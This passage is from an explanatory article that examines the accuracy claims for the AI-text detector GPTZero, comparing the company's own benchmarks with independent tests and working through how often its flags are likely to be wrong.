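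The polished label also covers different kinds of help. Adam and colleagues print a student's badly misspelled paragraph about a memoir and several edited versions of it. The version made with an instruction to fix spelling and grammar keeps most of the student's short, plain sentences. The version made with a general instruction to polish the text adds that the details "help paint a cozy, caring atmosphere". Many teachers would allow the corrections and object to the added interpretation, but both versions are examples of the same subclass.

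When Napier announced the label, GPTZero put 65% of about 10,000 AI-edited texts in the mixed class, 24% in AI and 11% in human. Some of the texts came from MixSet, a public collection of writing by people and models together. The technical report describes a later test on 4,631 polished texts:

| Result | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 4,175 | 90.2% |
| AI | 247 | 5.3% |
| Human | 205 | 4.4% |
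| Mixed | 4 | 0.1% |

The two tests used different texts, so the rise from 65% to 90% doesn't measure how much the detector improved. On average, the texts misclassified as AI had changed more from their originals than those misclassified as human. GPTZero probably selected the test texts with the same similarity limits as the training texts, and if so, the test left out many of the hardest cases.

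### Does a separate mixed class help?

Adam and colleagues trained three versions of the detector, changing only how they labeled mixed documents in the training data. They labeled these documents as mixed for the first version, as AI for the second, and as whichever class made up most of the sentences for the third. All three versions did about equally well on purely human and purely AI documents, with an AUC of around 96%.

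The test set for all three classes had 40,000 internal documents, of which 40% were human, 40% AI and 20% mixed. For the two versions without a mixed class, Adam and colleagues averaged the sentence scores and called a document mixed if the average fell in a middle range. The version with a mixed class was more accurate.

The ten-sentence examples show why. Both average 0.50, so the rule calls both mixed, even though the second document shows no sign of two authors. A detector trained on mixed documents can learn what a change of author looks like. But averaging is a weak baseline, and a rule that looked for clearly human and clearly AI sentences in the same document would have been a stronger test of whether GPTZero needs the extra class.

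Outside tests don't settle how well the labels work. *LLM-as-a-Coauthor* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called MixSet and tested twelve detectors on it, including GPTZero. Most detectors gave inconsistent answers, and human text that a model had lightly polished was especially difficult. But the experiment allowed only two answers, human or machine, so it could not test the mixed label.

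*Detecting AI-Generated Text in Educational Content* (Najjar, Ashqar and colleagues, 2025) tested all three classes on 200 short texts about cybersecurity, made from Wikipedia paragraphs, ChatGPT paragraphs and combinations of the two. GPTZero returned no classification for 32 of them. It classified the other 168 as follows:

| Actual class | Labeled AI | Labeled mixed | Labeled human |
|---|---|---|---|
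| AI | 3 | 56 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| Human | 0 | 15 | 18 |

GPTZero got 97 of the 200 texts right, or 48.5%, if the unclassified texts count as errors. Of the 59 AI texts it classified, it labeled 56 "mixed", so in this test a "mixed" label was very weak evidence that a person had contributed.

This result calls for caution. Najjar and colleagues don't name the version of GPTZero they tested, and they collected the paragraphs in September 2023. Their tables also conflict. The GPTZero table includes at least 76 mixed texts, but the table for their own detector, supposedly tested on the same 200 texts, can include at most 67. For their own detector, they also removed punctuation and common words from the paragraphs and reduced the remaining words to their base forms. They don't say whether GPTZero received the original paragraphs or these stripped versions, which don't resemble normal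 human or AI writing.

The result also depends heavily on how one counts "mixed". Under the rule Adam and Cui use for benchmarks, where mixed counts as AI, GPTZero flagged as AI all 59 of the AI texts it classified, but also 15 of the 33 human texts (45%).

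## How accurate is GPTZero, and who has checked?

GPTZero has published accuracy figures since 2023, and they have generally improved. The table's 2023 and 2024 figures come from *How AI Detection Benchmarking Works at GPTZero* by Tian, Cui and Adam. Adam and Cui reported the figures for version 4.3b, and GPTZero published the latest figures when it launched version 5.0 in autumn 2026.

| Date | Version | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
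|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Not given | 99% | 100% | 2% |
| August 2024, with mixed documents | Not given | 96.5% | 95.6% | 0.9% |
| 2026 | 4.3b | 99.76% | 99.60% | 0.08% |
| Autumn 2026 | 5.0 | 99.9% | Over 99% on four recent models | Below 0.03% |

Tian and colleagues also wrote that GPTZero kept its false positive rate at 1% or less, although their figure for November 2023 was 2%. They warned that anyone who claims 100% accuracy probably has a flaw in their data or method. In 2026, Adam and Cui reported 100% accuracy on 1,000 human and 1,000 AI essays. That result may be genuine, but a test with no errors can't show where the detector fails.

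The 0.08% figure is an average over four kinds of text, with 1,000 human-written examples of each. That is three errors in 4,000 texts, so the true rate for such texts could plausibly be from about 0.02% to 0.2%.

GPTZero says its figures for version 5.0 come from internal testing. It claims a false positive rate of 0.002%, or one in 50,000, for texts over 300 words. To establish a rate that low with the usual 95% confidence, the company would have to check about 150,000 human texts without finding a false positive. It hasn't published how many it checked. The largest test of student writing it describes used 10,402 essays from the PERSUADE collection, and it reports no false positives. That is a very good result, but on its own it only rules out rates above about 0.03%.

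### How the company tests itself

For each benchmark, Adam and Cui select human texts from GPTZero's database and try to exclude any that the detector trained on. They then have language models write a counterpart to each, using prompts that keep the details of the original but vary its tone and structure. The tests of version 4.3b used 250 texts each from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. Matching the texts is sensible because the detector can't succeed just by learning that people and models write about different subjects.

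But GPTZero chooses the texts, the prompts and the competitors, and each choice can favour its own detector. The human texts come from the same database as its training data, so they probably resemble the writing the detector was trained on. Competitors may have trained their detectors on quite different writing.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. GPTZero accepts texts as short as 250 characters, or about 50 words, and includes texts that short in its benchmarks, even though some competitors set a higher minimum. On essays, GPTZero's recall was 100% and its competitor Pangram's was 99.8%. On product reviews, which are often short, the figures were 99.0% and 86.6%. A school that only checks essays would gain almost nothing from GPTZero's advantage on reviews.

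Adam and Cui write that they make "(almost) every benchmark publicly available". However, they restrict three of the four datasets behind the headline figures (creative writing, essays and product reviews) to researchers who ask for access. They cite copyright and data usage policies, which is a reasonable explanation, but the public still can't inspect the essays on which GPTZero scored 100%.

The technical report has a similar problem. Its main text describes 2,000 texts for each kind of writing, with the AI half written by the same four models, but its appendix describes smaller and apparently older datasets, including 200 essays and 500 scientific abstracts written by Mistral models. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of standard datasets risks "cherry-picking", and call for a regularly updated public benchmark.

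Pangram's own comparison with GPTZero favours Pangram. On text by Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Pangram lists a recall of 99.91% for itself and 95.7% for GPTZero. Pangram acknowledges that the two companies tested different documents, and complains that GPTZero doesn't release its internal test data.

### Benchmarks from outside the company

RAID is a collection of 672,000 texts that outside researchers built for comparing detectors. It covers 11 kinds of writing, 12 language models, and 12 ways of disguising AI text, such as misspellings and synonyms. GPTZero reports that its detector caught 95.7% of the AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the human-written ones.

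RAID fixes the false positive rate at 1% so that it can compare detectors with different scales and cut-offs. Given 1,000 human texts, for instance, one would set the cut-off so that exactly ten of them scored above it, then count how many AI texts did. A detector with a usual false positive rate of 0.1% and one with a usual rate of 5% would both appear in the results at 1%. The results therefore show how well GPTZero separates human from AI text, but not how often it wrongly flags human text at its usual settings.

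GPTZero says the figure rises above 99% without discontinued models such as GPT-3.5. Leaving them out is probably fair for a teacher checking new homework, although it also removes some of the texts that were hardest for the detector. Every detector did worse on disguised text. GPTZero finished behind SpeedAI, a detector that focuses on China, so the post's title overstates the results by calling GPTZero "officially" the most accurate commercial detector. RAID also contains no mixed or polished documents.

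At the launch of version 5.0, GPTZero said it was the most accurate detector on 9 of 11 major benchmarks. It has given detailed figures for three:

- On DetectRL, an average F1 score of 97.34%.
- On Sem-Detect, 100% of AI texts caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.
- On a benchmark of peer reviews for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, 99.8% recall and no false positives.

Outsiders made the tests that GPTZero calls "third-party benchmarks", but they didn't necessarily run version 5.0 on them. *Sem-Detect* (2026) appeared in May, months before version 5.0, so the 100% can't come from the paper. The paper presents its own detector for AI-written peer reviews and compares it with others. It tests whether detectors can distinguish human reviews from AI ones, and whether they can catch AI reviews without flagging people who legitimately used a model to refine their writing. GPTZero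 doesn't say which task its 100% refers to, and the second is much closer to the disputes that arise in practice.

The DetectRL score is the least favorable of the three and perhaps the most informative. If GPTZero flagged no human texts as AI on that benchmark, its F1 score of 97.34% would mean it missed about 5% of the AI texts.

### The Chicago Booth dispute

Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, ran one of the larger independent tests. They report no conflicts of interest and first published their paper, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, on 26 August 2025. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 novel excerpts, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage,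 producing 7,968 AI texts.

In the September version of the paper, Jabarian and Imas report that GPTZero flagged about 14 of the human passages (0.71%) as AI-written. It missed about 0.2% of the texts by GPT-4.1, 0.9% of those by Claude Sonnet 4, 1.5% of those by Gemini and 2.9% of those by Claude Opus 4. GPTZero did worse on short texts. With a separate cut-off for each kind of writing, chosen to suit the test data, its false positive rate was zero on résumés but 2.4% on Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words.

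Jabarian and Imas concluded that Pangram was the best of the four detectors they tested and the only one that could keep false positives at 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. When they imposed that limit on GPTZero, its recall fell to zero, probably because of how its scores were distributed. GPTZero's false positive rate was the same at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, which suggests that some human passages had the highest possible score, as did most of the AI passages. If so, no cut-off could separate them, and GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

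GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used `average_generated_prob`, the average of the sentence scores, instead of the API's class probabilities or predicted class. They confirm in an appendix to the September version that they used the average. GPTZero is right that this field doesn't represent the detector's classification of a document. The company also complained that the researchers never contacted it. They don't appear to have replied publicly.

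It is less clear how much the mistake mattered. Almost no passage had an average score between 0.1 and 0.9, so the predicted class would probably have agreed with the average in most cases. The few human passages with high scores are the most likely exceptions, since GPTZero changes some doubtful AI verdicts to human before showing the result. The class probabilities might also have broken the ties at the top of the scale, which would undermine the finding that GPTZero couldn't meet the stricter limit.

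GPTZero then ran the test again using its predicted class:

| | False positives among 1,992 human texts | Missed among 7,968 AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, cut-off of 0.5 | About 14 | About 109 |
| GPTZero's rerun | 1 | 52 |

The rerun is a weak answer to the researchers because GPTZero changed the model as well as the field. The newer model is dated 18 December 2025, almost four months after the paper came out. The improvement could come from the correct field, the newer model or both. Running the new model with the old field as well would have shown how much each contributed.

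GPTZero says it hasn't "explicitly trained" on Jabarian and Imas's dataset. But they took their human passages from public collections, and GPTZero regularly gathers public datasets for training, so its training data may include some of the same passages.

The company also claims to have overtaken Pangram, its main competitor, which wrongly flagged one human text and missed 85 AI texts. GPTZero lists the labels that Pangram used "at the time the dataset was collected", so it may have compared its own December model with an older version of Pangram. The rerun supports the claim that GPTZero is very accurate on this kind of text, but it is weak evidence that GPTZero is better than Pangram.

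### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, tested GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai in June 2026. It used newer language models than the Booth study and recorded the exact version of each detector, which for GPTZero was the model dated 11 May 2026. Epoch used each detector's own verdict on the document at its default setting, which avoids the dispute over API fields.

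The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known authors, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific writing. All dated from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two passages for each author. For the first, the model read five of the author's passages and wrote a new one in the same style. For the second, it received only a basic prompt on the same topic, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog".

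| Text | GPTZero's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0 of 495 flagged | 0% |
| AI, basic prompt | 2 of 297 missed | 0.7% |
| AI, imitating an author | 32 of 297 missed | 10.8% |
| Imitated fiction | 2 of 99 missed | 2% |
| Imitated blogs | 6 of 99 missed | 6% |
| Imitated scientific writing | 24 of 99 missed | 24% |

GPTZero missed 12 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, or 36%. Scientific text was also hardest for the other two detectors, Pangram and Originality.ai. Across all the imitations, GPTZero missed 32 and Pangram 30, which is too close to say which is better. Originality.ai missed 53 and was the only one to flag any human writing as AI.

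The imitation result is worrying because anyone with five samples of their own writing can paste them into a chatbot, without paying for a special tool. The method may work less well for a student than for a published scientist, but Epoch didn't test student writing.

If the 495 human passages were independent, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. They weren't fully independent, because each writer contributed five, so the upper limit is somewhat higher. The writers were also professionals whose work had been online for years, and GPTZero may have trained on some of it.

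Epoch counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss, because none of the AI passages contained human writing. GPTZero counts a mixed verdict on an AI passage as a success in its own tests, and by that rule it would have missed 8.8% of the imitations instead of 10.8%. The choice of rule made no difference for human texts, because GPTZero didn't label any of them mixed.

Epoch also writes that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, which GPTZero says it stopped using in autumn 2023. The error doesn't affect the counts, because Epoch ran the real detector, but it shows how long the old explanation has persisted.

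### Other tests from 2026

GPTZero's launch announcement for version 5.0 cites several recent outside studies. In one, Chakrabarty tested 187 novels by African and diaspora authors, published between 2000 and 2026, to see whether detectors were biased against them. GPTZero rated every book 0.0% AI. This is good evidence about published novels, but it may not apply to student essays, because novels are much longer and have usually been professionally edited.

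In another study, Fortenbach and colleagues at the University of Washington compared four commercial detectors on control articles from ophthalmology. GPTZero did best, so they used it in their main study and found likely AI text in 25.7% of research articles and 21.6% of commentaries from 2025. Only the comparison on control articles tests the detector's accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the articles in the main study contained AI text.

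The company also cites Whitcomb's 2026 post, *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, as evidence that GPTZero is more accurate than Pangram on edited writing. The post is mostly a defence of Pangram. It quotes a 2026 paper in which Turnitin, Copyleaks and Pangram detected no AI text in fully human papers, while GPTZero "showed a small false positive rate". GPTZero's announcement doesn't mention this.

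### Altered AI text

Some people run AI text through a paraphrasing tool or a "humanizer", a service that rewrites it to evade detection. Adam and Cui tested version 4.3b on 1,000 AI texts altered by such methods, including more than 12 dedicated services, and reported a recall of 91.8%.

Jabarian and Imas found a much lower figure in their independent test. They put their AI passages through one such service, StealthGPT, and GPTZero caught only about 44% of the results overall. It missed between 26% and 77%, depending on the kind of text and the model that wrote it.

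The two tests used different versions of GPTZero, and Jabarian and Imas again relied on the average sentence score, so some of the gap may have closed since 2025. But the company's test was probably also easier. GPTZero trains on text from humanizer services, and for version 4.1b, Adam and colleagues refer to the same list of services for both training and testing, while a student may use a service that isn't on the list.

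### How many flags are wrong?

As the earlier example of 1,000 essays showed, the share of flags that are wrong depends on how many essays AI wrote as well as on the false positive rate:

wrong flags ÷ all flags = (1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + qr]

Here q is the share of essays written by AI, f is the false positive rate and r is the recall. If recall is 99%, the false positive rate is 1% and AI wrote 10% of the essays, about 8% of the flags are wrong. If AI wrote only 20 of 1,000 essays, the same detector correctly flags about 20 and wrongly flags about 10, so about a third of the flags are wrong.

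The table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, always with a recall of 99%.

| False positive rate | Where it comes from | Wrong flags if AI wrote 10% | Wrong flags if AI wrote 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Company's claim, 2024 | 8.3% | 33.1% |
| 0.71% | Jabarian and Imas, 2025 | 6.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.6% | Approximate upper limit from Epoch AI's test, 2026 | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| 0.08% | Company's test of version 4.3b, 2026 | 0.7% | 3.8% |
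| 0.03% | Company's upper limit for version 5.0, 2026 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

If the company's latest figures hold for ordinary schoolwork, a flag is strong evidence of AI use even where few students cheat. The independent tests are consistent with those figures but too small to confirm them. Epoch's result, for example, fits a false-positive rate of either 0.03% or 0.5%. If AI wrote 2% of the essays, about 1 in 70 flags would be wrong at the lower rate and 1 in 5 at the higher.
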